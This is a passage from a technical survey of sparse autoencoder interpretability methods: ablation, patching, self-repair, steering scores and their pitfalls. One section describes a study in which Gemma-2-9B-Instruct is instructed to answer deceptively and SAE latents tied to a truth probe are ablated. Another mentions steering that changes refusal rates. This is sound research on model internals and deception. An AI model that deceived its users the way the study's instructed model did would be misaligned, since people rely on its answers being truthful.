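Other tasks separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matches equivalent items, such as formal statements or terms in two languages, by the latents they share. The trained SAE significantly beat a random encoder of equal width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random encoder did worse than the raw activations. Sparse probing looks like a weaker test. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a dictionary read from the unembedding matrix of Gemma 3-4B kept 92 to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance probing accuracy. That dictionary comes from trained weights, so it isn't random, but it requires no SAE training.

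### SAEs on untrained transformers

The opposite experiment trains SAEs on a model that has not itself been trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, and others had random embeddings too. As a control, the team ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so a token got a different vector each time it appeared.

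A language model explained 100 latents from each SAE, and the score measured how well the explanations predicted which tokens activate a latent. In the smallest models, trained weights scored higher than random weights. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) likewise finds that standard SAE metrics don't separate a trained physics model from an untrained copy.

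A random network can pass on structure from its input. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z has only a few nonzero entries, one for each active feature. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, and an SAE can find them. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation and leave open how much of the result it accounts for.

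Researchers replying in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, and that an SAE can find them even in a random model. They also quoted a 2023 Anthropic control on a one-layer model with random weights, which produced many single-token latents, but the other latents made little sense. Heap and colleagues' data support this reply. In the trained models, each latent's top activations were spread over more distinct tokens in later layers, while in the random models they stayed concentrated on a few. The average interpretability score didn't reflect this difference.

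Training the model makes a large difference to SAE scores when researchers know what the model should represent. Shi and colleagues describe 2024 work by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on chess games. Using only latents that were precise on training games, the best SAEs reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, against 0.01 for SAEs on a copy of the transformer with random weights. The team still had to control for pieces on their starting squares. At layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, the score was 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them. Heap and colleagues object that chess may be a poor guide to language, because useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way that words are.

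These experiments show that a high average score isn't enough to conclude that an SAE has found features the model learned. They don't show that any particular latent is an artefact, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing beyond what a random network provides. The labels can also still be accurate. If a latent in a random transformer fires on every occurrence of "span" and nowhere else, "span" describes its activity perfectly, even though training didn't produce the latent and the transformer does no useful computation with it.

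### Should activation depend on the length of the stream?

A stronger activation doesn't always mean more of the feature, though the bands in the chess table are based on the assumption that it does. An encoder computes an inner product, which is the cosine between its direction and the activation vector, multiplied by both their lengths. Suppose the encoder direction has length 1. If one token's vector has length 100 and a cosine of 0.1 with that direction, and another's has length 20 and a cosine of 0.5, the latent's score is 10 for both. Most current language models rescale the stream before each component reads it, so later layers receive five times as much of the direction from the second token.

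Naihin and Stambler therefore propose a score with an adjustable dependence on length:

score = e^b · ‖x‖^a · cos(x, w) + bias

Here w is the encoder direction and x is the activation vector after subtracting the decoder's bias. With a = 1, the expression is the ordinary inner product up to a constant, and with a = 0, only direction matters. Training sets a and b. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, when all latents shared one value of a, it settled at 0.26. When each latent had its own value, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

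They tested which score better predicts a direction's effect. They removed each of a set of decoder directions from ordinary SAEs from the stream at many tokens, and measured the change in the model's output as a KL divergence. For each direction, they compared how strongly the cosine and the inner product correlated with that change. The cosine had the stronger correlation for about 44% of directions at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. In three models with an older form of normalisation, this share fell from about 90% in early layers to between 40 and 57% in late ones.

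So the inner product was the better guide at layer 9, and the cosine's advantage at later layers comes largely from comparing tokens whose stream vectors differ greatly in length. Among tokens with stream vectors of similar length, the cosine's win rate was only 40 to 70%. Naihin and Stambler consider the test biased against the cosine, since the length of the vector removed equals the inner product. But the test is also biased in the cosine's favor, because the cosine is the share of the stream's length that the direction accounts for, and the next component reads the stream only after rescaling. A higher cosine should therefore predict a larger effect for almost any direction, including one that represents nothing.

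SAEs trained with the new score reconstructed activations equally well at layer 18 and raised single-latent probing accuracy from 0.67 to 0.81. About 56,000 of the ordinary SAE's 64,000 live latents had no counterpart in the new one, and 86% of their firings fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. These latents may still carry information that the eight probing tasks don't cover. About 20% of latents were interpretable in both SAEs, and the ordinary SAE did slightly better on sentiment. On Gemma-2-2B, probing accuracy rose by only 3.4 percentage points.

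Researchers can apply the same idea to an existing SAE without retraining it. They divide each activation by the length of the residual stream vector at that token, then rank the firings again. If the chess latent's off-topic firings now rank lower, vector length was inflating them.

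## What does switching a feature off or forcing it on show?

A latent can fire on every relevant text even if no later layer reads its direction, as latent C did in the hand-built French example. So researchers test whether the model uses a latent by changing the latent's value partway through a run and comparing the output with that of an ordinary run. We can calculate one part of the effect by hand, but the rest depends on how every later layer responds.

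### The arithmetic of an ablation

Let h be the residual stream at one token, a the latent's value there and d its decoder direction. Zero ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − a·d

This removes one latent's contribution and leaves everything else in the stream, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Part of the change goes straight to the output, as in the rough formula for Liu and Deng's ablations. The final normalisation divides the stream by a scale s, which is proportional to the stream's length. If s stays the same and the later layers ignore the change, the logit of a token with unembedding vector u changes by

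direct effect = −a·(d·u) / s

Suppose a = 10, d·u = 0.6, s = 4 and the token's logit is 12. The direct effect is −1.5, so the logit falls to 10.5.

Usually s changes too, because removing a vector tends to shorten the stream. If s falls to 3.9, the token's score before normalisation drops from 48 to 42, and 42/3.9 is about 10.77. The logit has fallen by only 1.23. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the general formula for attention heads, and the same algebra holds for latents:

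change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) · logit + (s/s′) · direct effect

Here s′ is the scale after the ablation. In the example, the first term is 0.31 and the second is −1.54.

The rest of the effect passes through later attention heads and MLPs, which now read h′ instead of h. Computing this part exactly requires running the model with the change, but one backward pass is enough to estimate the total effect. It gives the gradient of the readout with respect to the stream, and the dot product of that gradient with the vector added to the stream predicts the change in the readout. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tested this estimate on SAEs for four models. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the prediction had the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases. For steering, it nearly always had the right sign when the steering strength equaled the latent's highest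 recorded activation. At five times that strength, the real effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted amount.

What an intervention shows also depends on how the output is measured. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers often measure the difference between two tokens' logits, or the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after the intervention. KL divergence detects any change in the distribution but not its direction. In Noël's measurements, 46% of ablations made the model's top token more likely, and only about 2 to 11% changed which token ranked first. A large KL divergence is therefore not evidence that the latent was promoting the model's prediction.

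### Zero, mean, patching and steering

All the standard interventions on a single latent add some multiple of d to the stream. They differ in the value that replaces a. With the numbers above and s held fixed, each unit of the latent is worth 0.15 logits:

| Intervention | New value of the latent | Direct effect | Claim that a clear effect supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.5 | The model needs the latent's contribution on this input |
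| Mean ablation | Its average, say 3 | −1.05 | The model needs the part that departs from the average |
| Patching | Its value on another prompt, say 12 | +0.3 | The difference between the prompts can act through this latent |
| Steering | Any chosen value, say 40 | +4.5 | The model responds to the direction |

Ablation tests whether a latent's contribution is necessary. If removing a French latent makes French continuations less likely, the model needed that contribution on that text, though the latent may not be enough to produce French by itself. Patching can test whether the latent's value is sufficient. Suppose two prompts differ only in language, and copying the value from the French prompt into the English one makes the model continue in French. The value is then sufficient, given the rest of the English prompt. Copying the English value into the French prompt tests necessity instead.

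Steering supports the weakest claim because it can put the model in a state that no text produces. For example, Bal's latent 78 produced feature 8 only when Bal forced the latent to a negative value, which its encoder can never output.

Zero can also be a strange value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these interventions on one scale. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on a matching false one, so the midpoint m is 5. Setting it to v gives the dose

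dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

On the true statement, the dose is 1 in an ordinary run, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the neuron takes its value from the false statement. Zero ablation gives (0 − 5)/(6 − 5) = −5, which pushes the signal five times as far towards "false" as a real false statement would. On the false statement, zero ablation gives (0 − 5)/(4 − 5) = +5, so it makes the "false" signal five times as strong instead of removing it.

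Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair of statements. Zero ablation is a more natural choice for a sparse latent. If a latent is 6 on the true statement and 0 on the false one, the midpoint is 3, so zero ablation gives a dose of −1, the same as patching from the false statement.

Interventions can also test whether a whole dictionary is necessary and sufficient for a task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". The right answer is "Anna", and they measured the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". To test sufficiency, they replaced the model's activations x with the dictionary's reconstructions x̂. To test necessity,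 they replaced x with the average reconstruction plus the error x − x̂, and compared the damage with the damage from replacing x with its mean. If keeping the error makes the damage much smaller, the error still contains information that the task needs.

They also edited activations by subtracting some of the latents active on one prompt and adding some of those active on another. They compared the effect with that of swapping in the other prompt's whole activation. They recorded how many latents each edit changed and how large the edit was, because any dictionary would succeed if it could replace the whole activation. The SAEs contained interpretable features for the task, but editing with them controlled the model less well than editing with dictionaries built from labelled prompts.

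### Matched controls

Removing almost any vector from the stream changes the output somewhat, so we need to know what removing a comparable vector would do. A matched control is a latent that lacks the property being tested but resembles the test latent in everything else that affects the result. If we are testing whether latents aligned with a token influence that token, the control should be in the same layer, fire at the same position and have a similar value of a·‖d‖, the length of the vector that ablation removes. Liu and Deng's controls matched ‖d‖ but not a.

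Noël found that latents whose decoder directions have a strong direct influence on the logits also tend to have larger ablation effects, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. In samples of a few hundred latents, the most strongly aligned ones mostly promoted real words, so matching on alignment would remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure.

Some properties of trained SAEs can't be matched in a random dictionary. For example, trained SAEs often have pairs of nearly identical decoder directions, while a random dictionary has almost none. In Google's released SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Noël found a weak correlation (0.22) between having a near-duplicate and having a larger effect when ablated. One might expect the opposite, because the near-duplicate still represents the concept after the ablation.

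### When later components compensate

An ablation can have little effect even if the model uses the component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In a simple case, a model outputs the larger of two signals, both equal to 1. Removing either signal leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0.

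GPT-2 small does something similar on the IOI task. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three changed the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

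Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair by subtracting the change in a component's direct effect from the total change in the logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They ablated heads one at a time in several models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head made the correct token more likely.

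Rushing and Nanda estimate that the final normalisation might account for 30% of self-repair. They examined one head, chosen because it showed this effect clearly. Zero ablation of the head reduced s, the number the normalisation divides by, on every token they examined. Mean ablation reduced it on 99% of tokens, and replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text reduced it on 91%.

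Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate head with and without the primary heads present. They rank candidates by how much the effect grows when the primary heads are removed. On the IOI task, a documented backup ranked above another head 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.94), compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. Some of this agreement is expected because earlier researchers also identified the backups by removing the name movers.

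Their control is more informative. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an AUC of 0.40, about chance level. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the recovered heads at their ordinary outputs, the margin fell sharply. This is good evidence that the change in those heads' outputs had been preserving the answer.

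Ahmad and colleagues instead propose that the compensating components were active before the removal. Suppose a core neuron adds 3 to the correct answer's margin and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1, for a net gain of 2. Removing the core neuron also removes the response, so the margin falls by 2 instead of 3. The later neuron has only stopped subtracting, but the smaller drop makes it look as if it repaired part of the damage.

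They tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in these core neurons and measured what 81 later components contributed to the answer. They fitted straight lines:

contribution = baseline + γ · dose

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. It was negative for 52 of those, which means that they oppose the core's signal. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the ordinary run and +3.9 when the dose was far enough in the opposite direction. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

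The good fit is evidence against backups that switch on only when the signal drops below a threshold. It is less clear how general the result is, because the task has one answer token and the team chose components that promote or suppress words about truth. In the team's test on the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed the law, all with negative slopes.

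In this study, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible because deleting a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its value on a matched prompt doesn't necessarily do so.

These experiments ablated heads and neurons, but removing a latent changes the input to the same later layers. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a latent.

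### When a patch opens a dormant path

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a patch can have a large effect through a direction that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch along a single direction v of length 1:

patched activation = h + (p′ − p)·v

Here p is the projection of h onto v, and p′ is the projection of the other prompt's activation. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and multiplies them by the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is therefore x. Suppose we run it on 1 and patch from a run on 5:

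| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units, equally weighted | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second unit can affect the output but is 0 on every input, so patching either unit alone does not change the output. Patching along the combined direction takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes part of it into the second, so the output changes as if that direction carried the input.

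MLP layers have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so its output weights ignore at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP that switched the model towards the wrong name on the IOI task. They compared it with a direction in the residual stream, by measuring how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the names:

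| What they patched | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, only the weights of the three name movers counted as later weights. The residual stream direction passed both checks, while the MLP direction lost most of its effect in the first and all of it in the second.

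*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the test can reject good explanations. In the toy network, the third unit is the faithful direction, but removing the part of it that the output weights ignore leaves only 20% of its effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than 1. Patching along its direction, as Makelov and colleagues define the test, requires rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say it would increase it. The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5. However, the supposedly illusory direction then also passes the test, because the output weights of a network with one output can read only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

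Wu and colleagues also argue that the MLP direction was never a real finding, since patching it changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. The logit difference can be misleading here, because it halves when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, even though the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that an effect of this size still matters, because several components often share a task and three such effects together would change the answer.

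In another experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other facts.

Finally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because the effects reflect the network's real geometry. They do, but that doesn't show that the model uses the direction on ordinary text. The strongest evidence that it doesn't is that the whole-MLP patch failed. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Neither result depends on the disputed test.

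An SAE latent could mislead us in the same way, because its encoder and decoder directions can differ. The activation along the encoder direction might vary with the concept without affecting later layers, while the activation along the decoder direction affects later layers but doesn't vary in ordinary text. Patching or ablating the latent would then change the output. One check is to patch the whole activation from a matched prompt. If the effect disappears, the latent's effect probably came from putting the residual stream in a state that ordinary text doesn't produce.

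### Which token to measure at

Even a well-controlled ablation gives different results at different tokens. Noël proposes four rules for reporting the effect of ablating a latent:

- Say at which token the effect was measured, and at how many tokens for each latent.
- Divide the effect by the length of the vector that the ablation removed.
- Leave out special tokens, and check that the SAE reconstructs activations as well as it should.
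- Give the range of results across reasonable ways of training the SAE.

The first rule addresses researchers' usual practice of ablating a latent at the token where it fires most strongly. That token depends on the SAE, so a comparison of two SAEs may measure the same feature at different tokens. Noël checked five papers that report single-latent ablations, including those by Templeton and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues. None reported the ablation positions in general, although Templeton and colleagues named the token in their case studies. The researchers may have controlled for position without saying so.

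To measure the problem, Noël trained six SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and six on layer 12 of Gemma-3-1B. The six SAEs for each model started from the same random weights, so latent 500, for example, began as the same direction in all six. The shared start matters because SAEs that differ only in their random start may share just 30% of their features. In each set, one SAE was the baseline, two had to keep their decoder directions close to the random start (cosines of 0.8 and 0.9), one had a learning rate ten times lower, one had 41 active latents instead of 82, and one saw the training text in a different order.

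Averaged over all pairs, two SAEs agreed on a latent's strongest token in 13.9% of cases for Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% for Gemma-3-1B, using 384 sequences of text. Choosing randomly among the tokens where each latent fires would give 3.5% agreement in Gemma-2-2B. Agreement in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, because a larger sample contains more tokens that could be the strongest.

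Noël then asked how much this affects comparisons between SAEs. Suppose latents 1 and 2 have effects of 4 and 1 in one SAE but 1 and 4 in another. Neither latent is stronger on average and neither SAE gives larger effects on average, so all the variation comes from the combination of latent and SAE. This latent-by-dictionary variance is what a researcher would normally read as disagreement between SAEs about which latents matter. Noël measured it with each SAE using its own strongest tokens, and again with all six using the same tokens:

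| Model | Latents compared | Variance at each SAE's own tokens | Variance at shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The shared tokens were those on which the latent fired in all six SAEs, ranked by its weakest activation among them. This rule favours tokens on which the SAEs already agree, so Noël tried another that started from each SAE's own top tokens. The estimated variance was still indistinguishable from zero (0.0%) for Gemma-2-2B but rose to 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, so part of the original reduction in Gemma-3-1B came from the selection rule.

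Position therefore explained most of the apparent disagreement, but that disagreement was a small share of the total variance. Differences between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE were much larger, making up 67.4% of the variance in an earlier run on 96 text sequences. Activation strength and position explained only 0.5% of those differences. An effect measured at one token is therefore weak evidence of what the latent does at others. These measurements also cover only the next-token prediction at the ablated token. They leave out the part of the effect that reaches later tokens, which varies with depth.

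To check that the problem wasn't limited to small training runs, Noël compared six SAEs for layer 12 from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. These SAEs have no common starting point, so Noël paired latents whose decoder directions were each other's closest match. Between 30 and 48% of pairs had the same strongest token, depending on which two SAEs were compared. Even among pairs with cosine similarities above 0.9, only 60.2% did.

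This confirms that fully trained SAEs choose different tokens, but they agree considerably more often than Noël's SAEs did. Noël expected SAEs with a shared starting point to agree more than any others, which would make 13.9% an overestimate for other SAEs. The Gemma Scope results suggest that it may be an underestimate, though the comparison isn't exact because the matching selected latents that were already similar. Released SAEs also can't show whether shared tokens reduce the variance, because that test requires a shared starting point.

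### Perturbation size, special tokens and training choices

Dividing an effect by the size of the intervention can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained SAE's latents with latents of similar frequency from an untrained, random dictionary. The trained latents' typical effect, measured by raw KL divergence, was 0.683 times that of the random ones (95% interval 0.459 to 0.961). When Noël divided each effect by the length of the vector removed, the ratio for the same latents and text was 1.687 (1.171 to 2.498).

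The reversal is possible because ablations vary greatly in size. The median length of the removed vector was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent. Raw KL divergence measures how much the output depends on the latent's contribution at its actual strength, while the normalised figure is closer to a measure of the model's sensitivity to the latent's direction.

Dividing the KL divergence by the vector's length doesn't fully correct for length, however. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the divergence and doubles the ratio. Reporting the raw divergence, the length and the ratio together is safer.

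Special tokens can distort measures of SAE quality because their activations are unusual. Gemma places a marker at the start of every text, and the residual stream vector there is far longer than elsewhere. The SAE reconstructs it badly, with a cosine of 0.44 between the activation and its reconstruction, compared with about 0.93 at other positions. Including this position lowered the explained variance of a Gemma Scope SAE from 0.863 to −3.5. Explained variance is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance, so −3.5 means the squared error was 4.5 times the variance. A researcher who averages over all positions could therefore mistake a good SAE for a useless one.

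The fourth rule exists because the result of a single comparison between SAEs may change with small changes in training. Noël compared the baseline SAE with the two whose decoders were kept near their random start. Per unit of length removed, the baseline's latents had 1.114 times the effect of the other SAE's latents in one comparison, with an interval that included 1, and 1.356 times in the other. Across these two comparisons and six others that also varied the learning rate, data order or number of active latents, the ratio ranged from 1.007 to 2.297. The largest ratios came from the SAE with 41 active latents, where removing one takes away more because half as many latents reconstruct the same activation.

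## Do the features that respond to a concept also produce the behaviour?

Researchers who want to steer a model usually choose a latent by reading the texts that activate it. If it fires on mentions of hair, they force it on and expect the model to write about hair. This assumes that the latent that detects a concept also produces it. Bal's latent 78 was a counterexample, since its direction could produce feature 8 but the latent never fired for that feature.

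A general reason to expect such gaps is that a detector's weights, such as those of an SAE's encoder, may reflect more than the signal of interest, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) warns. A good detector also has to cancel whatever else varies with the signal. In the French example, latent A's encoder direction, (1, −2), subtracts recipe content, which isn't part of what makes a text French.

### Input and output scores

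Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. Both of their scores start from a list of the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most according to the logit lens. For the input score, they take 20 to 100 texts on which the latent fires strongly and note the token in each text where it peaks:

input score = share of these peak tokens that are on the latent's list

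For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the largest activation of any latent there. They then find the highest-ranked token from the list. If it has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens,

P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

The rank makes little difference in practice. Gemma 2's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so a token ranked 2,560th still gets a factor of 0.99. Since most listed tokens have almost no probability on the neutral prompt before steering, the output score is roughly the probability of the most likely listed token after steering.

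One latent at layer 8 fires on forms of the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over. A latent at layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

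The "primary" latent is poor at making the model say "primary", but the model clearly uses it, because forcing the latent on made the model continue as if the last word had been "primary". A latent with a low output score therefore doesn't promote its own listed tokens, but it may still affect the output in other ways.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often promoted a word that goes with their top token instead of the token itself. For example, steering with a "contact" latent made the model write "lenses".

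The small overlap partly results from the definitions. The input score only measures whether a latent fires on the same tokens that it promotes. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so a latent that predicts "hair" well should seldom peak on "hair". The "hair" latent must still fire on something despite its input score of 0, perhaps on the words that usually come before "hair".

### Steering with selected latents

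To test whether the output score helps, Arad and colleagues steered with each latent on 50 neutral openings and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average count was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all latents, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no gain. Selecting by output score also raised the average within the later layers alone, where it was about 0.8 before selection. Some of this agreement is expected, because the score and the test use the same list of tokens.

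AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, is more independent. A language model judges whether the steered text contains the concept, is fluent and fits the instruction, and the final score combines the three on a scale from 0 to 2. These are results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns a steering direction from labelled texts) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
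| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| All SAE latents, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| All SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The two- to threefold improvement reported in the abstract is relative to AxBench's published SAE scores. Compared with the paper's own run without the filter, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and only 1.2-fold at layer 31.

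The filtered SAE score also isn't directly comparable to the other methods' scores. AxBench pairs each concept with a particular latent, so dropping a latent drops its concept from the SAE average, while the other methods were averaged over every concept. The results show that the output score predicts which latents will steer well, but not that SAEs can steer towards an arbitrary concept nearly as well as LoRA can. Prompting beats all of these methods by a wide margin.

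*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that steering with the latents whose activations best track a behaviour is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods.

Among latents that pass a test of output effects, weights can still help predict how hard each one must be pushed to change behaviour. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to latents that fire on harmful requests, then measured how hard they had to push each one to raise the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. At layer 20, latents whose decoder directions had closer neighbours in the dictionary tended to need a weaker push, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B. The correlation disappeared at layer 24 of the smaller model. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a latent also pushes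 along its neighbours' directions, which helps if those neighbours promote refusal too. If so, the latents that need the weakest push may also be the least specific, but the team left side effects for later work.

### Alignment and effect in a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) directly compared geometry with function in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. At layer 20, a linear probe with direction w separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98, where 1 is perfect). They asked which SAE latents carry the probe direction's effect on the answer.

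If f_i is the value of latent i, the probe's output is approximately

w·h ≈ sum of f_i · (w·d_i)

The team ranked latents in two ways. The alignment ranking uses the size of w·d_i, which depends only on the weights. The gradient ranking uses the average size of the gradient, with respect to f_i, of the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The top 100 latents in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

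They then removed several sets of 16 latents and counted how often the answer flipped:

| What they removed | How they chose it | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | Projected w out of the stream | 18.1% |
| Activation-aware set | Learned weights that rebuild the probe's output from f_i·(w·d_i) with few latents | 17.6% |
| Shared set | Near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
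| Most aligned set | Largest w·d_i, ignoring sign | 6.8% |
| Gradient set | Largest average slope, ignoring sign | 5.4% |
| Random set | Drawn at random | 0.7% |

The activation-aware and gradient figures come from a companion run in which the most aligned set flipped 6.1% of answers. The model always gave a valid answer, so the flips weren't a sign of general breakdown.

The most aligned latents had about half as much effect on behaviour as the shared set, although removing them took away more of the stream's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%) and moved the probe's output more than three times as far. A researcher who chose between the sets by how much they changed the probe's output would therefore have chosen the one with less effect on behaviour.

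Alignment was still somewhat useful, since the most aligned set flipped nearly ten times as many answers as the random set. The activation-aware set, which did almost as well as removing the whole direction, was also chosen using w·d_i, multiplied by how strongly each latent fires. Only 3 of its 16 latents were among the 16 most aligned. This set also moved the probe's output further than any other set, so latents that matter to the probe can also matter to the model.

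The gradient ranking has the opposite gap, because it ignores how active a latent is. The effect of ablating a latent is roughly its activation f_i times the slope, so ablating a latent with zero activation has no effect even if the slope is large. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared set works because its latents are both active and aligned, but the gradient ranking was almost unrelated to average activation (correlation 0.07), so it can't have selected for activity. None of the sets used the product of activation and slope, which would have been the natural comparison.

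The flips are also weak evidence about deception. Before ablation, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing the shared set turned 86 of those answers (12%) to "False" and 4 of the other 90 (4%) to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. So the ablation mostly weakened a strong tendency to answer "True", in one model at one layer. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't make the model honest.

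### The geometry of feature effects

Even a latent that matters may not have the same effect on every prompt. Ablation always removes a multiple of the same decoder direction, but the later layers respond to it differently depending on the rest of the stream. For a small push, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses a linear approximation:

change in output ≈ J(h)·d

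Here J(h) is the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the stream, and it depends on h. Suppose the conditional enrichment neuron that strengthens "review" had writing weights five times as long. When the gate's input is 3, adding one unit of evidence for "review" before the neuron would leave about 15.3 more units after it. When the gate's input is −1, adding the same unit would leave 0.35 units less. Steering would then promote "review" on one prompt and suppress it on the other.

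Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how common such variation is. They took up to 64 contexts in which a latent fires, removed it in each, and recorded the change in every token's logit, which gave one vector of 256,000 entries per context. They scaled these vectors to length 1 and averaged the cosines between all pairs. The average is 1 if the latent always changes the logits in the same direction, and near 0 if its effects are unrelated. They called the effects a single direction if the average was at least 0.8. Otherwise, they looked for weaker patterns, such as effects at opposite ends of one axis or effects within a space of up to eight dimensions.

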